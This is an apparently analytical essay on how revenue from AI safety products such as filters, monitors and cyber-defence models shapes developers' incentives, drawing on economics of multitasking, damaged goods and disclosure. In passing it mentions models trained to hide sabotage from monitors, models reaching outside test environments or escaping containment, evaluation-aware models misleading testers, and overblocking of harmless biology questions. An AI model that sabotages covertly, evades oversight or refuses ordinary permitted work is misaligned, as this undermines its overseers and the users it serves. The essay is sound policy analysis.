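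Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure one of the tasks. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If both draw on the same limited attention, and detail is essential, a bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to neglect detail. The result assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Many safety researchers probably would, since they care about the problem.

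A school can consider both tasks when it sets the bonus, but people who buy a filter pay what it is worth to them and have no reason to consider the developer's other task. The developer's managers must therefore decide how much sales should influence which task staff work on when they could do either.

In a simple example, a safety team of 10 people can work on a filter or on research that has no buyer. The most useful jobs get done first, so an extra person on research is worth 10 minus the number already there, and an extra person on the filter is worth 6 minus the number already there. The team's leader moves people until an extra person would be worth the same in either place. That happens with 7 people on research and 3 on the filter, when an extra person is worth 3 on either.

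Now the developer starts selling the filter, and the leader receives credit worth 4 for each person working on it. The team splits evenly, with 5 people on the filter and 5 on research. If the sales also pay for two more staff, it splits 6 and 6, so there is still less research than before. Research returns to its old level only when the team has 14 people.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A developer could give its filter to a product division with sales targets and give its research group a fixed budget that doesn't depend on sales. It could also bar the research group from product work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict outside activities most when the main job is hard to measure.

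Even in separate divisions, the two groups compete for the same company's computing power, and executives have to decide how to divide it. Separation also makes it harder for the filter team to share anything it learns that could help the research.

### Does saleable work reduce extreme risks?

The team's split matters less if work on the filter also helps against extreme risks. The table below shows the team's total effort against extreme risks if each person on the filter contributes nothing to it, and if each contributes half as much as a researcher. Each researcher counts as 1.

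| Team | On research | On the filter | Total if filter work contributes nothing | Total if it contributes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, filter not for sale | 7 | 3 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 10 people, filter for sale | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 12 people, filter for sale | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 14 people, filter for sale | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10.5 |

Without new staff, selling the filter lowers the total in both cases. With two new people, it raises the total if a person working on the filter contributes more than a third as much as a researcher. The argument that revenue funds safety work and the argument that product work transfers therefore depend on each other, because the less a team grows, the more its product work has to transfer.

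In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn distinguishes transfer over time from transfer between problems. Over time, he expects tools for running evaluations to keep working as AI systems change, or at least to be easier to adapt than to rebuild. Methods for examining a model's internals should carry over in part. Computer security often depends on what a system can access, regardless of its design. Monitors could remain useful even if people can no longer follow a model's reasoning, because its exchanges with other systems, such as the code it writes, will probably stay readable for longer.

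He is more cautious about whether work on one problem helps with another, and accepts that the problems customers widely want solved differ in many ways from the extreme ones. He thinks the two kinds overlap usefully where solving both depends on developing the same method, as with monitors, or where the solution to an everyday problem is already part of the solution to an extreme one, as with access controls.

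Anthropic's filters suggest that a method shared between two kinds of risk still needs specialised work for each. The company uses similar classifiers, small AI systems that flag dangerous requests, for both biology and cybersecurity. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes what it took to improve the biology version. Staff rewrote the rules that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, consulted experts, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. An engineer who had spent a year stopping leaks of credit card numbers would know a good deal about building such a filter, but not which questions about viruses it should block.

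Some safety work has too little connection with any product to be sold. Hobbhahn would keep almost all theoretical research out of profit-making companies. This includes agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation rigorously. He says much the same of AI governance, though he thinks some consulting might be profitable. Other research could make money on a small scale but wouldn't attract investors, and he suggests housing it in a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organisation. A frontier developer could easily afford such a division, provided managers didn't judge it by its sales.

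Hobbhahn's examples of companies getting "pulled sideways" all begin with useful safety work:

- A company builds safety evaluations for AI developers, who then ask for tests of capability and for training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise). These are more profitable.
- A company builds safety monitors, finds that customers will pay more to use them for analysing what a model can do, and moves its staff to that.
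- A company serves AI developers, finds that there are too few of them to support it, and turns to other businesses whose problems have no clear connection with extreme risks.

At each step, someone can argue that the change will help safety in the end. Capability work might pay for a larger safety budget, and the company might learn to build better monitors in general by building one for ordinary faults. Hobbhahn thinks such arguments are sometimes true but very hard to distinguish from motivated reasoning, and he worries about this in his own case. An independent company would have to drift into capability work, but a frontier developer already does it, so a safety team there may face the same pull from colleagues as well as from customers.

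At least for monitors, a company could directly test whether commercial improvements also help detect hidden sabotage. It could take a monitor it had improved using customers' everyday failures and run it, without further tuning, on models that researchers had trained to hide sabotage. If the monitor caught no more sabotage than its earlier version, the commercial work would have contributed little to detecting it.

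### What researchers at developers publish

Developers' published papers give some evidence of which problems they choose to work on. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers by topic, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They considered whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its models more useful.

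The largest group, 39% of the papers, dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training. Researchers first developed this kind of training for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so companies had a strong commercial reason to pursue it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to work on three other topics:

- Model organisms of misalignment, which are simple models that researchers build to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. There was one paper.
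- Safety by design, which looks for fundamentally safer ways of building AI. There were two.
- Multi-agent safety, which concerns harm arising from interactions between AI systems. There were none, though DeepMind had done relevant work that the search missed.

Model organisms might even expose a company to lawsuits, since evidence that it knew of a danger could help to show negligence.

Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, fits the commercial explanation less well. Delaney and colleagues thought most customers would barely notice progress in it, yet it accounted for 24% of the papers. Most of these papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney's group suggested that the company's history and values might be the reason. Interpretability research can also attract technical recruits and might eventually help engineers build more useful models.

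This map is more than two years old, and developers have since given more attention to models that might act against instructions. Before releasing its new models in September 2026, Anthropic checked whether they would try to reach resources outside their test environment, and found that they did so less often than their predecessors (Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*). The company admitted that its automated audit gave less visibility into settings with several agents. Delaney and colleagues expected slow progress in several areas, including this one, but several agents may also just be harder to test than one.

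A larger study makes the link between demand and research less clear. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems that arise once people are using AI, such as errors in medicine and finance, misinformation, manipulation and false statements by models.

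Developers have published less on these subjects than one would expect if they simply studied what worried their customers. Hospitals and banks buy AI, and a false statement can hurt them directly, but company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly of models before release. Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that developers have little wish to publish evidence of harm that could lead to lawsuits or help competitors. The second is that many of their researchers come from an intellectual tradition concerned with existential risk, which treats the model itself as the main source of danger. If the second explanation is right, some of the work on extreme risks comes from researchers' beliefs rather than customer demand.

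Papers are a poor measure of work on products, though. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection. Developers sell filters, so they clearly work on them, and most of that work must go unpublished. Delaney and colleagues made a similar point about defences against attack, which a company may keep secret so that attackers can't study them. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find papers on high-stakes problems, so they could have missed papers on a general training method that happened to reduce false statements.

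Their counts by subject give the commercial explanation some support. Papers on accuracy, which covers false statements and coding errors, made up about 1.6% of the companies' output and 0.8% of the universities'. For misinformation, the shares were 0.5% and 1.5%. This fits the commercial explanation because inaccurate answers annoy the customer, while misinformation mostly deceives other people. Medicine doesn't fit, because companies gave it less than half the share that universities did. The numbers are also small, and the difference in accuracy rests on 24 company papers.

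### Customers who want fewer safeguards

Customer demand can also work against safeguards that protect people other than the customer. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it redirected almost all questions about biology to a less capable model. Even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

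Anthropic was accepting a commercial cost to protect outsiders, but using a crude filter that blocked too much also let it start selling the model sooner. The company explained that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Anthropic then eased some safeguards in response to customers' concerns about refusals, Axios reported in September.

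The 85% cut in biology interventions came mainly from teaching the filter to recognise harmless questions that it had been blocking as a precaution. Anthropic continued to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The 60% cut in cybersecurity interventions came partly from a policy change that lets users of the updated model, Fable 5.1, search software for vulnerabilities, but not write programs that exploit them. This helps defenders, who need to find flaws before they can repair them, but it also helps attackers, who start by finding the same flaws.

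Anthropic says it made the model more useful without compromising safety. That may be true, but customers would have pushed for the changes even if it weren't, because they notice when a filter blocks a legitimate request and rarely find out when it lets a dangerous one through. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem therefore arises within a single filter, where customers reward the company for reducing false alarms and nobody outside it pays for reducing missed attacks. Anthropic did check for missed attacks. It confirmed that the new biology filter still generally caught harmful requests, and it commissioned two outside organisations to test the cybersecurity safeguards.

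Customer pressure didn't remove every restriction. Anthropic's Fable 5 originally gave worse answers, without notice, to people who appeared to be developing competing AI models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that after researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and kept the restriction but made it visible. Developers can also relax safeguards for some customers only. Anthropic gives vetted biologists and security specialists fewer restrictions, and OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first.

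Customers' own safety conflicted with the safety of others over privacy. Anthropic initially required businesses to let it store their data so it could look for misuse, but many wanted it to store nothing. It worked with more than 100 customers on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, Anthropic can still detect misuse, and the customer does any human review unless the two agree otherwise. This protects the customer's secrets well, but it protects outsiders less well if the customer misuses the model, because the customer would then be reviewing its own conduct.

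## When a developer profits from a danger it helps create

Revenue from safety tools could work against core safety more directly if people buy more of the tools when AI is more dangerous. Critics make roughly this charge against the cyber-defence businesses that OpenAI and Anthropic built in 2026. The Indian newspaper Mint wrote that the two companies were inviting suspicion of a "create-a-gap-and-fill-it" business model.

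The charge that a developer profits from a danger it helps create does not require bad intent. It holds whenever demand for the tool rises with the remaining hazard, because removing the hazard would then reduce the company's sales. In the profit equation, this is the case where tool revenue falls as core safety rises.

Critics tend to conflate three accusations that need different evidence. A developer might leave its own model unsafe so that it can sell the missing protection as an add-on. It might earn money from hazards that all developers contribute to, and so have less reason to want them reduced. Or it might earn money from public alarm, whether or not the danger is as great as people think.

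### The cyber-defence businesses of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to sell it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

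Anthropic then widened access. It added about 150 organisations in June, and in August it began using the successor model, Mythos 5, to run Claude Security's scans for corporate customers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access.

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May. Its Blue version uses OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, and its Red version gives approved organisations specialised models for riskier jobs, such as simulated attacks. Much of the business goes through other companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and consultancies such as Accenture and PwC, which can build the models into what they sell. These partners control the models, and their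 customers receive only the results. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to make a lot of money from cybersecurity. Anthropic's prospectus called it "one of our most important near-term opportunities", and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it would become a "huge business" for her company over the next two years. Both are quoted in Hindustan Times' *Hackers are running riot with AI. Its makers want to cash in*, which put worldwide spending on security software at $150 billion last year. Friar has given no revenue forecast, but the research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts that the leading developers could together earn more than $50 billion in 2027, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Labs Could Earn $50 Billion From Cyber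 Defense in 2027*. That figure deserves some caution because it would be a third of last year's market, and the firm's evidence on deal sizes came from the developers' own investor-relations teams.

### Protection sold as an add-on

Economists have long known that a company can gain by making its product worse. In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) gave the example of IBM's LaserPrinter E, the company's ordinary laser printer with added instructions that made it print at half the speed. IBM could sell the slow printer cheaply without losing the higher price that busy offices would pay for the fast one.

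The same reasoning applies to a protection such as a security log, which records who opened which files. In an invented example, including the log costs the seller of an email service nothing. Ten large customers value the service at 60 without the log and 100 with it, and 30 small customers value the service at 50 without the log and 55 with it.

| What the seller offers | Customers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
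| Log included for everyone, at 55 | 40 | 2,200 |
| Log included, at 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Plain service at 50, service with log at 90 | 30 plain, 10 with log | **2,400** |

In the last row, the seller can't charge large customers more than 90, because they could instead buy the plain service for 10 less than it is worth to them. The seller earns most by withholding a free protection from the 30 small customers. People who write to those customers also lose protection for their messages, a loss not included in the table.

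Deneckere and McAfee showed that selling a damaged version of a product alongside the good one can benefit everyone, including buyers of the good version, if the seller would otherwise have set a price that only large customers could afford. So charging separately for protection doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off.

Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explained in *Shrouded Attributes* why competition may not end the practice. In their model, some buyers forget about the add-on when they compare prices, and others plan ahead and avoid it. Suppose a product costs 100 to supply, the add-on costs nothing and sells for 30, and half the buyers pay for it. Competing sellers will cut the basic price to 85. Buyers who plan ahead spend 10 on a substitute for the add-on and pay 95 in total, while the others pay 115. An honest rival that included everything for 100 and explained the trick would win no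 customers, because buyers who understood it would buy the basic product and the substitute for 95.

A company choosing an AI agent may compare subscription prices but not think about monitoring until something goes wrong. Evidence that a developer was exploiting this would be a protection it had already built and switched off, a price far above cost, or a record of a manager refusing to include the protection because sales would suffer.

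The cyber businesses don't fit this pattern well. Scans with Mythos 5 involve "no separate add-on", according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Ordinary customers lack the dangerous ability, since Anthropic blocked the riskier cyber skills in the widely available Fable 5 and kept fuller access for vetted defenders. This looks a little like IBM's slow printer, but a company that was only separating rich customers from poor ones would sell the full version to anyone who paid. Anthropic checks who its applicants are, and vets those at the top level together with the US government.

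The checks can also shut out people with an urgent need. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face ran into safeguards on American models while investigating and used a Chinese model instead.

### Hazards that the whole industry raises

A developer can sell defences against attacks that criminals carry out with any company's model. Suppose companies spend $10 billion a year on such defences, and that spending rises in proportion to the hazard. One developer's model accounts for 20% of the hazard, and the developer sells 10% of the defences. If the developer halves the hazard from its own model, the total hazard falls by 10%, spending falls by $1 billion, and the developer loses $100 million in sales. If a rival's careless release raises the total hazard by 10%, the developer gains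 $100 million in sales without being blamed for the increase.

A large company would probably give up $100 million to avoid becoming known as hackers' preferred supplier, so it has little incentive to neglect the safety of its own model. It has a stronger incentive to be relaxed about hazards from other developers' models, because reducing them takes effort, brings no particular credit and shrinks the market for safety tools. For example, it might put less work into sharing safeguards with rivals or supporting rules that bind the whole industry.

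Good evidence of this would be a developer opposing a rule that would have made attacks rarer, while its internal sales forecasts relied on the attacks continuing. Nobody has published such evidence. The nearest complaint came from Public Citizen, an American consumer group. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking governments to fund cyber defence and give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. Public Citizen's JB Branch responded that technology companies had fought "tooth and nail" against regulation and were now asking for help with dangers they had helped to create (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*).

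Branch may be right about much of the industry, but Anthropic says it has called for regulation for several years. Companies also have an ordinary reason to oppose rules, because complying costs money, so opposition alone can't prove that anyone was protecting sales of defensive tools.

A scanner that works reduces demand for further scans. In *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, one founder told Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) that many of the flaws these tools were repairing came from older systems. Spending may therefore jump and then decline once companies have cleaned up their old code. But a more capable model can find flaws that earlier checks missed, as Mythos did in a line of FFmpeg's code that had passed five million tests. Each large improvement in models gives customers a reason to scan their old code again, and the developer that made the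 improvement can sell them the scan.

Cyber revenue rewards a developer for making models more capable. The developer has many other reasons to do that, since capable models also sell better for programming and other uses. Cyber revenue adds to this pressure, even where it gives the developer no reason to leave a particular model unsafe.

### Public alarm

Frightened customers may buy more protection even when the danger hasn't changed. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an opinion piece published shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos, argued that fear had become the industry's best sales pitch. It recalled that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it with little consequence. Dotan and colleagues accepted that OpenAI's concern about the Hugging Face break-in might be genuine, but had no doubt that a climate of panic helped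 sell cyber defence.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to a broader version of the charge, that companies warn about catastrophe to raise their share prices or keep out competitors. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Several company leaders also gave these warnings before they had companies.

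This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still choose when to speak and which danger to stress. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026) that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from present harms such as military uses of AI. And the survey asked about extinction, which code scanners are not expected to prevent.

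A clearer sign of profiteering would be a developer warning much more than independent experts do about the particular dangers its products address. On cyberattacks, outsiders seem nearly as worried as developers. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Washington research institute CSIS says most assessments suggest that China already has models with similar hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

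Patrick Garrity is more sceptical. He works at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, and has been checking Anthropic's claims against its public records. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports Garrity's finding that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws Glasswing has made public. Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger, or defenders may have acted before attackers did.

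### Rivals, early access and free help

Anthropic's main reply is that the danger was coming anyway. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Competitors did catch up quickly. In September, Collinear AI published a test of finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic's best available model passed less than half the tasks, and a new Google model scored 71% a month later.

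The reply justifies giving such a model to defenders first better than it justifies training the model. If every developer reasons that the others will go ahead, they all go ahead, and the hazard arrives sooner than if they had all waited. The reply does weaken the charge in another way, though. If a developer's restraint would barely change the total hazard, it would also barely change the developer's sales of defences, so those sales give the developer little reason to be careless.

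The second reply is that defenders need a head start. Anthropic gave up revenue by holding Mythos Preview back from general sale, which a company that wanted flaws to stay unfixed would be unlikely to do. OpenAI made a similar sacrifice in August, when it delayed its Astra model after tests showed critical hacking abilities. A few days later, it gave vetted defenders a version of an older model with fewer restrictions on security work (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

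Glasswing's partners used their head start to find at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. It is much less clear how many they repaired. In November, Garrity counted 5,276 real and distinct flaws in Anthropic's public register, with only 217, or about 4%, marked as fixed. The register may well leave out flaws that partners found and repaired in their own code. But the count suggests that the free reports are arriving faster than the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, can deal with them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen of those described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

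Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, and said it would shift its support towards that work. Both companies also sell models that help with the repairs, so a backlog of known flaws is a reason to buy more AI.

Finally, the developers point out that they give a lot of the help away.

| Developer and date | What it offered | Form |
|---|---|---|
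| Anthropic, April | Up to $100 million for Glasswing participants | Credits for Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, April | $4 million for open-source organisations | Cash donations |
| Anthropic, August | $35 million for securing open-source software | Credits for Claude |
| OpenAI, September | $1 billion for utilities, local governments, small banks and others | Subsidised access, training and support |
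| OpenAI, September | Half-price Daybreak Blue for government defenders | Discount |

Only $4 million of this is clearly cash. OpenAI's $1 billion is credit for its own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets a target of using up the credit within six months. Government defenders who want the more powerful Daybreak Red pay the standard price.

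The help may still be very valuable to a small water utility with no security staff. OpenAI says that after recent attacks on American water systems, utilities used its support to develop and check repairs while the water kept running. But the developer spends only computing power and staff time on a credit, and the recipient's staff learn to use one company's product. Mint warned that such packages could make it expensive for customers to switch.

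### Microsoft's two businesses

Microsoft made a comparable offer in 2021, when it promised the US government $150 million of technical help with security after a series of serious hacks. It also let agencies try its more expensive security licences free for a limited time. Former employees said the company expected agencies to keep the upgrades and start paying because switching away would be difficult, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2024. Microsoft said its only aim was to meet an urgent government request.

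Microsoft is the closest precedent for a developer that sells safety tools, because it makes software that attackers constantly break into and also sells protection against break-ins. In January 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the security business had brought in more than $20 billion over the previous year. That was about a tenth of the company's revenue and double the figure from two years earlier.

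A few months later, hackers linked to China got into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to verify sign-ins to consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's systems let them use it on business and government accounts too. They read mail at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

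The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023, before Microsoft did. Its analysts had set up an alert based on a detailed log of which messages someone had opened, and they had that log because the department paid for a premium licence. Victims with cheaper licences did not have this log. Senator Ron Wyden compared this to selling a car and charging extra for the seatbelts. Just over a week after the intrusion became public, Microsoft promised to include more of the logs at no extra cost, and federal agencies began to receive them in February 2024.

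The logs closely match the theory of damaged goods. Microsoft had already built the protection but withheld it from customers who paid less, and it changed its policy so quickly that including the protection can't have been prohibitively expensive. Some of the harm also fell on outsiders, such as people whose letters to an official were obtained by a hacker.

### Neglect or a perverse incentive?

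The missing logs made the intrusion harder to notice, but they didn't cause it. In *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. But the company replaced such keys by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no automated process to take over and no alarm for old keys still in use. It also never established how the hackers got the key, and took months to correct a public statement suggesting that it had.

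Tool revenue seems unlikely to explain any of this. Microsoft sold nothing that would protect customers from the theft of Microsoft's own key, so leaving the key in use brought in no sales. The Board also found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. One of the companies it compared was Google, which had bought the security firm Mandiant in 2022 and so was also selling protection to customers. If selling security led companies to neglect their own, Google should have had the same problem.

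Ordinary commercial pressure more convincingly explains at least one earlier failure. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, told ProPublica that he spent years warning of a flaw that Russian hackers later used against US agencies. He said managers resisted a fix partly because admitting the flaw could hurt the company's chances of winning government cloud contracts. Those contracts were for the main product. Microsoft said protecting customers was always its highest priority.

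I would not completely separate neglect from incentive, because a company that sells security tools may lose less than others do from its own failures. Some alarmed customers leave, but others buy the premium licence. The tool business would then somewhat reduce what each mistake costs the company, even if it caused none of them.

In response to the Board, Microsoft said in 2024 that cybersecurity work would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus and received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received, although his total pay rose to $79 million. The company also reported that it now stored the keys in special hardware and replaced them automatically.

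The record since then is mixed. In July 2025, attackers broke into SharePoint document servers at hundreds of organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, after Microsoft's first patch did not fully fix the flaw. That September, Wyden wrote to regulators that Microsoft had become like "an arsonist selling firefighting services". The Board could not check whether its advice had been followed, because the government had dismissed its members in January 2025.

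AI developers' own failures have looked more like the old key than the premium logs. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew models could break out of their test environments and had not taken basic measures to prevent it. The interview describes laboratories racing to ship products with the security culture of a group of graduate students. OpenAI's poor containment gave it nothing to sell to Hugging Face. Still, Friar's comments on the company's priorities are not very reassuring. She called cybersecurity "a big driver" of the business and said in the same interview that holding back a new model for more safety work did not involve a major shift of computing power towards safety (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*).

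### What would reverse the incentive

Liability would make a developer pay for some of the harm that drives demand for its safety tools. In the earlier numerical example, each additional unit of core safety reduced tool revenue by 2 and spared outsiders harm worth 4. If courts charged the developer for half of that harm, the lower liability would offset the lost revenue, and the developer would choose the same level of safety as one with no tools business and no liability. If courts charged it for all of the harm, it would choose a higher level.

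The incentives that liability creates depend on what it covers. Mint asked whether developers should bear some liability when their agents identify flaws that attackers exploit before anyone can repair them. That would encourage developers to help with repairs, but it could also discourage them from looking for flaws or telling anyone what they found. Liability for attacks that criminals carry out with the developer's own model avoids this problem, but requires victims to prove which model the criminals used. In October 2026, for example, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026), the exchange's disclosures don't link the theft to AI, let alone to a particular company's model.

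Competition from safer models works well against developers selling safety add-ons for their own models, provided that customers can tell which models are safer. A bank that is tired of paying to filter one developer's agents can switch to another's. Such competition does much less about hazards that the whole industry raises, because the bank doesn't choose the model its attackers use, and criminals will look for the least guarded one they can find. Competition among sellers of defences would help a little more with these hazards, since a developer with a small share of that market gains little when attacks increase. Established security firms have built up customers' trust over years, and some people in the trade doubt that developers will ever match it. But if those firms run their products on the developers' models, part of the money still goes to the developers.

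A company can't profit from withholding protections that it includes by default. The Review Board recommended this approach for logs, saying that cloud companies should provide a minimum standard of logging as a routine service at no extra charge. For AI tools, the pricing method also matters. Because Anthropic charges for Claude Security scans by the token, it earns more when customers have more to scan and more reason to worry. Under a flat subscription that covered every scan, each additional scan would use Anthropic's computing power without bringing in revenue, so Anthropic would benefit from anything that let customers scan less often, including fewer attacks.

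## Whether sellers of safety want outside verification

A developer that sells a safety tool has to persuade customers that it works, which they can't easily judge for themselves. One way is to let an outside body check the tool. Selling tools could make a developer more or less willing to allow such checks, depending on what its customers accept as proof.

If a bank won't buy from a developer without an independent test result, the developer has a reason to arrange a test, because passing brings in sales. Another bank might be satisfied with the developer's own evidence, such as a dashboard showing that a filter blocked 10,000 attacks last month. The dashboard can't show how many attacks got through, but if the bank accepts it in place of an outside test, the developer gains little by paying for one. A bad result could also hurt both its model business and its tool business.

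### When a check is worth the risk

Some invented figures show how these effects combine. Suppose passing a check gains the developer 10, failing loses it 20, and the check costs 1 either way. If its chance of passing is p, volunteering is worth

10p − 20(1 − p) − 1

This equals 30p − 21, so the developer volunteers if p is above 0.70. In general,

threshold = (loss + cost) / (gain + loss)

Now suppose the developer also sells tools, and a failure would cost it 35 because it would damage both businesses.

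| Situation | Gain from passing | Loss from failing | Volunteers if its chance of passing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool business | 10 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Tool buyers require the certificate | 25 | 35 | 0.60 |
| Tool buyers don't require it | 10 | 35 | 0.80 |
| All buyers accept the developer's dashboard instead | 2 | 35 | 0.97 |

A developer with a 75% chance of passing would volunteer for verification if it sold no tools or if its tool customers demanded the certificate, but not if those customers were indifferent. When failing means a loss of 35, selling tools makes the developer more willing to volunteer only if it raises the gain from passing, which is otherwise 10, to more than about 16.4.

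The threshold of 0.60 assumes that buyers of the tools want a certificate for the model, which may not be true. A company that uses Google's Model Armor to protect a model from one of Google's rivals wants to know whether the filter works, and has little reason to ask how safe Gemini is. Its demand for proof could lead to a very thorough test of the filter but leave the developer's core safety unchecked.

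### Reading silence as bad news

In these examples, a developer that declines the check loses nothing. But in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers can lose so much by staying silent that nearly all of them disclose. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold some but can't misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes that the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

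Suppose five developers have models worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to buyers who can't tell them apart. If all five keep quiet, buyers will pay the average, 3, for any of them. The developer whose model is worth 5 gains 2 by proving it. Buyers then know that the other four are worth 2.5 on average, so the developer with the 4 discloses too. That lowers the average of the rest to 2, and the process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the only developer still quiet is the worst one, which has nothing to gain by disclosing.

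If proof costs 0.6, unravelling stops early. The developer with the 3 still discloses, but the developer with the 2 does not, because it would have only 1.4 left after paying for proof and can get 1.5 by staying silent along with the worst developer.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the basic result. Most of them fit frontier AI badly.

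| Assumption | Fit with frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Quality lies on a single scale | Poor. A model can resist prompt injection well and still help a poisoner. |
| Sellers know their own quality | Partial. Developers know more than customers, but a model that recognises a test can mislead them too. |
| Disclosure costs nothing | Poor for deep checks, which take up staff time and can expose trade secrets. |
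| Sellers don't respond strategically to one another | Poor. There are few frontier developers, and they watch one another closely. |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Good for protection against leaks, poor for protection of strangers. |
| Buyers all want the same thing | Poor. Some want fewer safeguards. |
| Buyers judge silent sellers correctly | Doubtful. Many buyers may not notice the silence. |
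| Buyers know the range of quality on offer | Poor. Nobody has an agreed scale for the safety of models. |

The assumption about how buyers judge silent developers probably matters most. If buyers still treated them as average, they would pay 3 for a silent developer's model, and only the two best developers would disclose. Dranove and Jin suggest that something similar happens with hospitals, because patients may still believe that their own providers are above average even when those providers disclose nothing. Restaurants have not usually displayed their hygiene reports until the law required it.

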